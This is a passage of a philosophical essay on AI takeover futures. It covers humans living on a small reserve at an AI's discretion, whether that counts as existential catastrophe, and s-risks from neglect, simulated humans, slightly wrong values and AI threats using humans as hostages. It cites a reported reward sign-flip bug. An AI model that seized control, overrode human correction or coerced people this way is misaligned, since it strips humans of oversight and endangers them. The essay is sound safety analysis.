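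It is also unclear whom the humans would be unequal to. If the AI has no experiences, its life cannot go better than Anna's, any more than a glacier's can. If its galaxies are full of beings with lives of their own, equal shares might be tiny. Eight billion humans among 8 × 10²¹ equally deserving minds would be entitled to exactly a trillionth. (The AI could arrange this by creating the other minds itself, so an egalitarian would need a rule about who may create new claimants.)

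An objection to how the AI got its share is more convincing than an objection to the size of the gap. Nesov notes that humanity is currently the only known claimant to these resources, and the AI would have shut it out by force. But nobody owned the distant galaxies, and although a thief who leaves the victim with everything they could use has still done wrong, the reasons have little to do with equality.

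### Living at the AI's discretion

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests. An enslaved person with a kind owner is dominated even if the owner never gives an order, because he could give one whenever he liked. The enslaved person has to hope that the owner's mood lasts, and has good reason to flatter him. Pettit objects to the common view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, because it would count this person as free. On his account, freedom requires protection against the owner's power, even if the owner never uses it.

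In later work Pettit used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and indulges her in nearly everything, although he forbids her to eat macaroons. The law of the time would have backed him if he had forbidden much more, so Nora can do mostly as she likes only because he lets her.

In the best version of the small-share future, the AI doesn't interfere with people's choices, even trivial ones. Anyone who defines freedom as non-interference should count these people among the freest who ever lived. Pettit would say they are not free, however happy they are, as long as the AI could end the arrangement at will.

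An AI could give humans a guaranteed reserve, with their own parliaments and courts and a promise never to intervene. The United States made a similar promise in an 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, agreeing to take no more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men there consented. Congress later opened the land to settlers without enough valid signatures, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to override the treaty. The tribes had governed themselves, but Pettit would say they were dominated even before Congress cancelled the guarantee, because it had the power to do so.

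San Marino is in a better position because, although Italy surrounds it and could quickly occupy it, other governments, international courts and many Italian voters would object. A human reserve could have similar protection if several AIs divided the universe and each had the means and a reason to stop the others from interfering with it. A single AI could instead rebuild itself so that it could no longer break its promise. That would remove the power Pettit objects to, but the humans would have trouble checking that it had. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without fear or any need to flatter. People would fail this test even if they only suspected that the AI could still break its promise.

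Nesov plays down this kind of dependence. He writes that physics doesn't coerce humans even though they obey its laws in every detail, so people could also make their own decisions in a world shaped by a superintelligence. But physics differs from the kind master Pettit objects to, because a master can decide to restrict people more, so they have to stay on good terms with him.

Nesov's better point is that humanity would live under superintelligent governance even if AI developers succeeded. An AI that did exactly what its builders intended would also be able to close every parliament on Earth. Pettit could answer that such an AI does not dominate people if they can correct or replace it when they disagree with it. This is a real difference between the two futures, but by the same reasoning, even a benevolent AI would dominate people if they could no longer correct it.

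Some philosophers think Pettit asks too much. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that people's freedom depends on how probable interference is, and by that measure a sufficiently reliable AI would leave people almost entirely free. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that even in the best democracy, some group of citizens could always overpower any given citizen by joining forces, so nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense. But a lone superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, whereas a would-be tyrant in a democracy has to persuade a great many people to help, and they may refuse.

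A reserve that the AI could not revoke would therefore answer most of this complaint. Humans would have no say over what happened in other galaxies, but people are not usually dominated by decisions that don't affect their own lives. The Swiss, for example, are not dominated by Canada just because they can't vote there. But they can move to Canada if it lets them, and permanently confining humans to the reserve would itself be a major interference in their lives.

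### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Soares's main complaint has little to do with how people on the reserve live. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, three of which leave survivors. He uses *technological maturity* to mean productivity and control over nature close to the physical maximum.

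| Kind of catastrophe | Definition | Does a comfortable small share fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Only if the AI withholds technology |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Yes, if value depends mainly on resources |
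| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them | Only if the takeover comes after that |

Bostrom calls a future "dismally flawed" if it realises only a small part of the value it could have had. This is an unusual use of "dismally", since the future's inhabitants need not be unhappy. He even includes futures with vast numbers of very happy minds, if they lack some other crucial ingredient.

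Ord also recognises catastrophes with survivors, including an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form with little or no value. His underlying definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, could also cover a comfortable reserve, even though that doesn't sound like a dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his explanation that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". In an example of his that is closer to the reserve, parents who decide not to educate their child cause no immediate suffering, but they may have settled that the child's life will go far less well than it could have.

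The people affected may not know about the loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only the dictators' inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow them. Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe occurred when the dictators took over, not when people found out. Humans on a reserve might likewise spend a million years wrongly expecting the AI to let them settle the next galaxy.

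### Counting value by resources

If value is proportional to the resources that people use well, extinction has a value of 0. If a future in which humans use the whole cosmic endowment well has a value of 1, then one in which they live comfortably on a trillionth of it has a value of 10⁻¹². The takeover has then destroyed 99.9999999999 per cent of the possible value.

Bostrom quotes a passage in which Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and have a long future. His result reverses if nobody dies but humanity is left with a small share and can never recover its prospects. On the proportional view,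 going from full control to the reserve then loses about a trillion times as much as going from the reserve to extinction.

The reserve could still contain a great deal of human life. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length if it stayed habitable for a billion years, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for biological humans throughout the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years. A trillionth of that is 10²² years, ten thousand times what the Earth alone could provide. With digital minds, his bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years, and a trillionth of that is 10⁴² years. Someone who had only considered life on Earth might see a takeover that led to this as extremely good news.

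Yudkowsky and Soares compare the share with what humanity could have had. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" if so tiny a share is all that humanity saves. They describe humanity as confined to a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with love, laughter and life. The image is effective partly because it combines two complaints, that a terrarium is small and that its owner can take off the lid. A human civilisation with a billion stars, under a guarantee that nobody could revoke, would have lost just as much potential but would look much less like a terrarium.

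Many people doubt that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in stars adds one unit of value, starting from zero at one star. If 10²² stars are in reach, all of them together are worth 22 units, and a reserve of a trillionth of them is worth 10, or 45 per cent as much. Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe could mean losing a large fraction of the future's expected value, and says that either 50 or 90 per cent would be a reasonable threshold. Being left with only the reserve would mean losing 55 per cent, which is a catastrophe at the first threshold but not at the second. If the scale started from the sunlight that reaches Earth rather than from a whole star, the reserve would retain about 62 per cent of the value, and the loss would not be a catastrophe at either threshold.

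Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the human future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society, and the hope that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren. People on a reserve could continue almost all of this. On Adams's view, they would have lost something if the AI had closed off a large part of the project, but would have kept far more than a trillionth of it. Whether the small share is a catastrophe depends much more on which of these theories of value one accepts than on any fact about the reserve.

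### Futures that survive and fall short

Humans who kept control might waste most of the universe themselves. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays, separates *surviving*, which means avoiding near-term catastrophe, from *flourishing*, which means how good the future is if humanity does avoid it. He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future is on average 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would then add

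(1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future ideal would add

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72

which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. MacAskill doesn't conclude that flourishing deserves more attention, because he is unsure how much anyone can do about it.

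He counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive, with a value of roughly zero. On the proportional view this is fair, since a trillionth of the resources is zero for most purposes. But the people on the reserve would be healthy and rich, and would probably say they had survived. Their lives would resemble what MacAskill calls a *common-sense utopia*, a society like the present one without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want. He thinks such a society might be only slightly better than today's world, compared with the best feasible one.

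A free humanity could choose the common-sense utopia, stay near home and leave the galaxies unused. By the proportional measure, its future would then be about as good as life on the reserve. But free people could still change their minds in a thousand years. Bostrom gives this a lot of weight, because people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable and so have reason to stay able to find out and change course. MacAskill aims for a state he calls *viatopia*, in which society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. An AI could let people on the reserve think as long and as well as they liked, but they would have only a trillionth of the resources with which to act on their conclusions.

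His figures also imply a smaller loss. If human control would on average have achieved 10 per cent of what was feasible, a takeover destroys only that 10 per cent, which is still a hundred billion times the value of the reserve.

### What the AI does with the rest

So far the calculation has given the AI's galaxies no value. Let *q* be the value the AI creates per unit of resources, compared with the best use humans could have made of them. The whole future is then worth

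*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

If *s* is a trillionth and *q* is only a billionth, the AI's part of the universe holds a thousand times as much value as the humans' part. If *q* is above a tenth, the future is better than MacAskill's average human future. An impartial observer would have to judge the takeover almost entirely by what the AI did with its part.

The standard definitions allow for this. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, and he sees no reason to care about the biological species as such. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's remark that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. Greaves notes that an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe even if humans die out and the AI feels nothing, as long as it creates large numbers of beings whose lives go well. Nesov is stricter and excludes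 alien AIs from the future of humanity unless people come to understand and endorse them on reflection.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect *q* to be close to zero because they predict lifeless galaxies. Bostrom gives the same outcome as an example of a flawed realization, describing a rich and capable civilisation of machines with nobody there to enjoy the wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right, but their prediction is hard to reconcile with the best version of the reserve. An AI that takes good care of eight billion people shares at least one human value, and it might apply that value a little in its other projects. It could also fill some of those projects with suffering, which would make *q* negative.

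Even a high *q* would not satisfy everyone. Someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe could then be glad that the AI had won, but people who mind living at another's discretion would still object, however much joy there was in other galaxies.

### What people care about

The participant who in 2023 found Christiano's 50 per cent warning too mild also objected to his talk of AI caring slightly about people. The objection was that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on what people want would give them back control of a great deal, and most people might find this almost as good as never having lost control. This seemed to imply a small utopia in which people alive now led longer and happier lives than they would have had without AI. Some readers might prefer equal chances of death and that utopia to a long halt in AI development, during which they would probably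 die of old age.

Another participant answered that the small utopia doesn't follow, because the AI might also have stronger wishes about humans that conflict with theirs. Christiano replied that he had mentioned the loss of control in the same sentence as the risk of death. He put "no control over the future, 50% you die" at about 70 per cent as alarming as the same loss of control with a 90 per cent chance of death. If alarm simply adds up, with *L* for the loss of control and *D* for certain death, this means

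*L* + 0.5*D* = 0.7(*L* + 0.9*D*)

and so *L* is about 0.43*D*. Losing control of the future while everyone lives would then be a little over two-fifths as alarming as dying. Christiano gave the 70 per cent offhand, and he may not accept what follows from it. But the figure is far from both extremes. Someone who cared only about staying alive would put *L* at zero, and someone who counted value by resources would find the deaths almost irrelevant next to the loss of control.

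In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman objected to predictions of certain death because he thought most people are near the first extreme and care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Soares disagreed. He accepted that many people say this when asked, but guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken. MacAskill sides with Shulman about people as they are now, and writes that both their self-interest and their moral views make them care much more about near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing.

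Most people are far from valuing futures in proportion to the resources humans keep. Suppose someone could choose between a guarantee that humans live comfortably on a trillionth of the universe's resources and a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance that humans keep all of them, with death for everyone otherwise. On the proportional view, the gamble is worth a thousand times as much as the guarantee. Hardly anyone would take it on behalf of their children, and it is hard to believe they would all change their minds after thinking harder.

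But Soares's claim was weaker and could be true even if everybody refused the gamble. People pay to protect wildernesses they will never visit and grieve when a language dies out. Many would probably give up some comfort to keep the stars open to their descendants.

Nesov thinks it would be reasonable for humanity to wait as long as a thousand years before creating superintelligence. By Ord's figures, humanity would lose one part in five million of the reachable universe by waiting, but might lose nearly all of it in a takeover. Nesov considers the other dangers of waiting manageable, because they come almost entirely from humans, and a society able to enforce the pause could probably control those dangers too. But about 60 million people die each year, and at that rate 60 billion would die during the wait. Nesov replies that people who want to live to see the future could have their bodies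 frozen. He says that few people choose this, which suggests they don't take the argument from longer lives very seriously. One of his readers, however, declined because he doubted that whoever woke up would be him.

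## When survival becomes large-scale suffering

Someone who would gladly live on a trillionth of the universe's resources probably assumes that the AI would treat people decently. But some conditions are so bad that people would rather die. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. People often cope with such conditions better than they expected, but some choose euthanasia where the law allows it. An AI with the goal of keeping every human alive might not allow euthanasia.

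### Definitions

A *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*, is a risk of suffering on a much larger scale than that of one miserable population. Sotala and Gloor define it as a risk of extreme suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the same comparison in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). In 2019 they revised the wording to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, meaning significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and might be able to prevent. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* uses the revised version.

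Tobias Baumann, another researcher in this field, has compared large-scale suffering to several different baselines. Baumann (2017) wrote of suffering "vastly exceeding anything we've done so far", which seems to leave out suffering that humans didn't cause. In a footnote to *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than there is now, and he adds that even factory farming falls short of that. In his 2022 book, quoted in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025), he goes back to a comparison with all suffering on Earth so far.

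Under any of these definitions, an event can be an s-risk even if the future is good overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that also contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity's potential may be almost intact, but Althaus and Gloor still count the event that created the unhappy beings as an s-risk.

Sotala and Gloor also describe two kinds of bad outcome that have no minimum size. In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some point in time have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness. In a *pan-generational* one, the same is true of all the people who will ever live. If an AI kept 4,000 people alive and nobody else existed, 2,001 lives filled mostly with suffering would be enough for a net suffering outcome, even if the rest were happy. By this measure, keeping humans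 alive in bad conditions could easily be worse than an empty universe without coming close to an s-risk.

### Eight billion people against all of history

How long would a badly kept humanity take to accumulate as much suffering as there has been on Earth so far? Demographers estimate that roughly 110 billion people lived and died before the 8 billion now alive. Many died as children, so assume an average life of 30 years. Together they lived

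110 × 10⁹ × 30 = 3.3 × 10¹² years

and 8 billion people would live as many years in about 410.

This estimate assumes that earlier people suffered as much per year as the people the AI keeps. If earlier people spent a twentieth of their lives in severe suffering and the captives spent half of theirs, the captives would catch up in about 41 years. But the definition requires suffering "vastly exceeding" that of the past. If that means a thousand times as much, 8 billion people would need 410,000 years at equal rates, which is longer than humans have existed. If they suffered ten times as much per year, they would need 41,000 years.

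The answer changes completely if animals count. Suppose that ten trillion wild vertebrates, mostly fish, have been alive at any one time over the past 500 million years, and 10¹⁹ insects over the past 400 million. These are very rough guesses, and the table gives a year of any animal's life the same weight as a year of a human's.

| Whose past life-years count | Total | Time for 8 billion people to match it | Time for 4,000 people |
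|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.3 × 10¹² | 410 years | 825 million years |
| Humans and other vertebrates | 5 × 10²¹ | 625 billion years | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ years |
| Insects as well | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ years | 10²⁴ years |

If a fish's year matters a thousandth as much as a person's, as someone might think, 8 billion people in misery would still take 625 million years, rather than 625 billion, to match the suffering of the past.

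These futures would also have trouble meeting the other definitions. If 1 per cent of people are in severe suffering today, putting everyone in that condition would multiply the number by a hundred, or two orders of magnitude. This calculation leaves out the farm animals that Baumann includes in current suffering. Under Althaus and Gloor's revised definition, the suffering of 8 billion people might not be significant if the rest of the universe could end up full of suffering minds.

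Whether survival becomes large-scale suffering depends mostly on how many people there are. Knutsson points out that a fixed number of lives, even horrible and very long ones, would contain far less severe misery than if somebody could keep creating new ones. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Together, those minds would live through as many years as all earlier humans in about 10 microseconds, and as many as all earlier vertebrates in under five hours. A trillionth of the reachable universe contains at least a billion stars, so a share small enough to be negligible to an AI is still large enough for an s-risk.

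The torment of 8 billion people would be one of the worst things ever to happen, whether or not it met a definition that researchers wrote for suffering on a galactic scale.

### Neglect

An AI that let people on a reserve starve or die of curable diseases would have enough resources to help them, so it would have to be indifferent to their suffering or have a goal that conflicted with relieving it.

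Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people keep animals in factory farms because that is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. An AI with galaxies at its disposal would have enough resources for almost any humane option. But that abundance helps only if the AI prefers the humane option at least slightly. Althaus and Gloor warn that an AI with no such preference would accept suffering for even the slightest benefit to its goals.

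Wild animals are a useful comparison because a population can survive even if most of its members die young. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a year. In a stable population, an average of two of her young live long enough to replace their parents, and nearly all the others die before or soon after hatching. If such young fish can suffer, a typical cod's life may consist mainly of an early and unpleasant death, even when the population is healthy. Althaus and Gloor treat suffering in nature as weak evidence of what an indifferent process can produce, since evolution brought it about without anyone wanting it.

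Humans have far fewer children, so their lives would never be as bad as that on average. But before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood. In a stable population, the number of births each year is the population divided by the life expectancy. If an AI kept 8 billion people alive with a life expectancy of 30, there would be about 270 million births a year. If child mortality were as high as it was before modern medicine, some 130 million of those children would die before they grew up. Today, about 5 million children a year die before age five.

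However, neglect alone would not cause this. People already have doctors, vaccines and sewers, and would keep using them if left alone. Neglect becomes a serious danger when the AI has first taken something away. For example, it might ban advanced computer chips to stop people from building a rival, and many hospital scanners and drug factories would stop working without them. Or it might value humans as a natural phenomenon and regard medicine as interference, much as Soulé advised biologists not to rescue fledglings.

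Even in a reserve like this, many people might be glad to be alive. Sotala and Gloor mention research in the slums of Calcutta, where people were less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than an outsider might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son. The research mostly measured how people judged their lives rather than how they felt from day to day, so it can't rule out a great deal of suffering. But it does suggest that many people would prefer life in a poor and neglected reserve to death.

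A very slight concern for suffering would be enough to prevent most of the harm, because curing people would take almost none of the AI's resources. Concern for the species alone would not be enough, and an AI that tracked only the number of humans might even consider medicine unnecessary, since the species survived for hundreds of thousands of years without it.

### Humans as subjects of study

An AI that kept humans to learn from them would have a more direct reason to let them suffer. Baumann lists experiments on sentient beings among the possible sources of *incidental* s-risks, in which suffering is a by-product of some other goal. An AI might want to know how people behave in a famine, or how a war would have gone under another general, and it could not find out from people who were always safe and well fed.

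Most of the suffering would probably be in simulations. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. His example is an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them.

This could reach an astronomical scale very quickly. If simulating a person takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, simulating every human life so far would take about

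3.3 × 10¹² years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10³⁵ operations

The commenter who doubted that people with bodies could survive a takeover assumed a future computer that performs 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram. One kilogram of it could rerun every human life, though not the world around them, in about a second. Both figures are guesses, but if they were too optimistic by a factor of a billion, the rerun would still take only about thirty years, and the AI could shorten that by building a bigger computer.

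The AI probably wouldn't turn whole galaxies into laboratories, because it would learn less from each further study. But even one kilogram of matter could be enough to cause suffering on a large scale.

The main uncertainty is whether anyone would be suffering. Nobody knows whether a simulated person has experiences, or how detailed the simulation would have to be. Suffering might require a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggests, and an AI might be able to leave that self-model out of its simulations. The AI might also predict people well enough from a crude model, as a traffic engineer predicts a jam without simulating each driver's thoughts.

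This danger also depends little on whether humans survive. An AI that had killed everyone could run the same simulations from brain scans or historical records. Surviving humans would add relatively few people to the total number suffering, however badly the AI treated them.

### Nearly human values

Brian Tomasik, who wrote some of the earliest work on s-risks, has argued that an AI whose goals are slightly wrong could cause more suffering than one whose goals are nothing like human ones. If an AI's only goal were to make paperclips, it would have little use for humans and might fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing. An AI with nearly human values would try to create people or similar beings, so a mistake about how they should live could affect an enormous number of minds.

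Sotala and Gloor make a similar argument about what Bostrom calls flawed realization. Their example is that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned human values from the historical record might pick up a scruple like that and rank it above relief from pain. It might also learn to value punishment, since crowds have often gathered to watch it.

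Most AIs with almost the right values would probably cause milder harms, such as boredom from a life without novelty or embarrassment from a lack of privacy. Severe suffering requires a more specific mistake, such as giving no weight to pain, or valuing struggle or retribution for its own sake.

An error could also reverse a goal. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a coding mistake had flipped the sign of the reward for a language model they were training. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Yudkowsky has proposed guarding against a similar accident in a superintelligence by never giving it a complete account of human values, *V*, to maximise. A small change could make such an AI maximise −*V* instead, whereas an AI with a more limited goal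 would lack the information needed to find the states that people consider worse than death.

This precaution has a drawback for anyone who hopes that an AI would care slightly about humans. Putting less about what people want into its goals makes it less able to torment them by mistake, but also gives it less reason to treat them well. Developers can at most keep knowledge of human suffering out of the AI's goals, because language models learn a great deal about it from their training text.

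Making human survival more likely may also make large-scale suffering more likely. Suppose a training method raises the chance that an AI keeps humans alive after a takeover from 10 to 50 per cent, and one in ten of the AIs that keep humans alive makes them miserable. The chance that humans live well then rises from 9 to 45 per cent, and the chance that they live in misery rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Most people would probably accept this trade-off, but someone who believes, as some philosophers do, that no amount of happiness can make up for torture might reject it.

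In 2023, the participant who thought an AI might have a slight wish for arbitrary power over others suggested that it might also enjoy watching its enemies suffer. The participant thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, they might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on the sum of such desires. Christiano replied that evolution had given humans much stronger reasons to be spiteful than training gives AIs, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training. The participant suggested that it might if developers trained AIs to compete with each other, or tried to teach them a sense of justice that turned vindictive.

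Christiano is probably right about how most AIs are trained to answer questions and write code. His reply is weaker against the possibility that an AI would copy spite from human writing, which contains plenty of it. His own case for kindness relied partly on human writing, and if training on text can make an AI slightly kind, it is hard to rule out that it also makes the AI slightly spiteful.

### Hostages

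An AI might also hurt people deliberately to influence someone who cared about them. It could threaten the same aliens or distant humans who might pay it to spare people. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt mentions threats as one reason an AI might do something terrible to a powerless group that hardly anyone would otherwise have reason to harm. He thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

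Let *g* be what the AI gains if its target gives in, *c* what it loses by carrying out the threat, and *p* the chance that the target gives in. Making the threat pays on average if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Hurting captive humans would take very few resources, so *c* might be a millionth of *g*. The threat would then be worth making if the target had even slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of giving in. At those odds, the target would almost always refuse, and an AI that had bound itself to carry out its threats would then hurt the humans. Humans would be convenient hostages because they take so few resources to keep, which is also the main reason to hope that an AI would spare them.

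If the target never gives in and the AI knows it, *p* is zero and the AI can only lose by making threats. Advanced civilisations might well adopt such a policy, since giving in to one blackmailer attracts others. But they would need to make the policy credible, and an AI might still commit to a threat before learning that its target would refuse.

Baumann suggests giving AIs *surrogate goals* as a precaution. Developers would make an AI object to something that otherwise doesn't matter, such as the destruction of a certain kind of platinum sphere, as strongly as it objects to human suffering. An enemy could then threaten the spheres instead of people just as effectively, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. Nobody knows how to build a surrogate goal that would last, and it would protect humans only from threats against AIs that had one.

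Sotala and Gloor point out that concern about suffering can invite threats. If developers gave an AI a fallback goal of reducing suffering, rival AIs would have an incentive to create suffering to control that AI. They would not need the original humans, since simulated victims might work just as well. Living humans would be in particular danger only if the threatened AI cared about them specifically.

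### How bad, and how likely

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with strange preferences about humans, left over from training, could create universes somewhat worse than empty ones. But he expects these to be much less bad than *optimized suffering*, in which an AI arranges matter to produce as much suffering as possible. Making eight billion people suffer for a billion years would be terrible, and would total 8 × 10¹⁸ years of suffering. Optimized suffering could be far larger, because Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁴ years of digital life, about 10³⁵ times as many.

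When the participant who feared spite asked Christiano to say more about the worst outcomes, he answered that he didn't think misaligned AI accounted for most s-risk, and that he wasn't sure s-risk was higher if AI was misaligned. The participant replied that people should hear about it anyway. Another reader thought that threats by an AI at war with humanity could be a substantial source of s-risk.

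Some scenarios in the literature support Christiano. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who build an obedient AI and tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million wanted to torture people, 8,000 people would have a planet or galaxy where they could do it. Dictatorship, religious persecution and the wish for revenge come from humans, and an AI that served its users faithfully could make all three far more powerful. A misaligned AI, by contrast, usually has no reason to make suffering a goal.

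An indifferent AI might still cause suffering by accident, in the humans it kept or in its own machinery. Althaus and Gloor argue that there are many ways this could happen, and that people tend to underestimate the chance of at least one of many unlikely events. If ten independent scenarios each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one came true would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. But these scenarios are not independent, because most require the AI to create or keep conscious minds and to give no weight to how they feel. If one came true, the others would tend to be more likely too. Althaus and Gloor also concede that an indifferent AI could create happiness by accident.

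The easiest harm to imagine for humans kept alive by an AI is neglect. It could ruin billions of lives, but an AI with even a slight concern for people's pain would have little reason to allow it. Threats and simulations could involve far more victims, but predictions about them rely on guesses about how aliens would bargain and whether simulated people would be conscious, which nobody can yet check.

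Knutsson's approach to such risks doesn't depend on estimating them precisely. He argues that exposing people without their consent to a risk of extreme suffering is especially wrong when it is done for a *pure benefit*, meaning one that doesn't make anything less bad. A driver may be justified in speeding to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but isn't justified in doing so only to increase somebody's pleasure.

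Sparing the people alive at a takeover resembles the drive to the hospital, because it saves them from being killed. Breeding new generations on a reserve is harder to justify this way. Those children could not consent to the risk, and if nobody created them, they would not exist to miss anything. Critics could reply that the same reasoning counts against ordinary parents, who also cannot guarantee their children a bearable life. But ordinary parents can usually do something if their child is in pain, while parents on a reserve might have to rely on an AI that had never promised to help.
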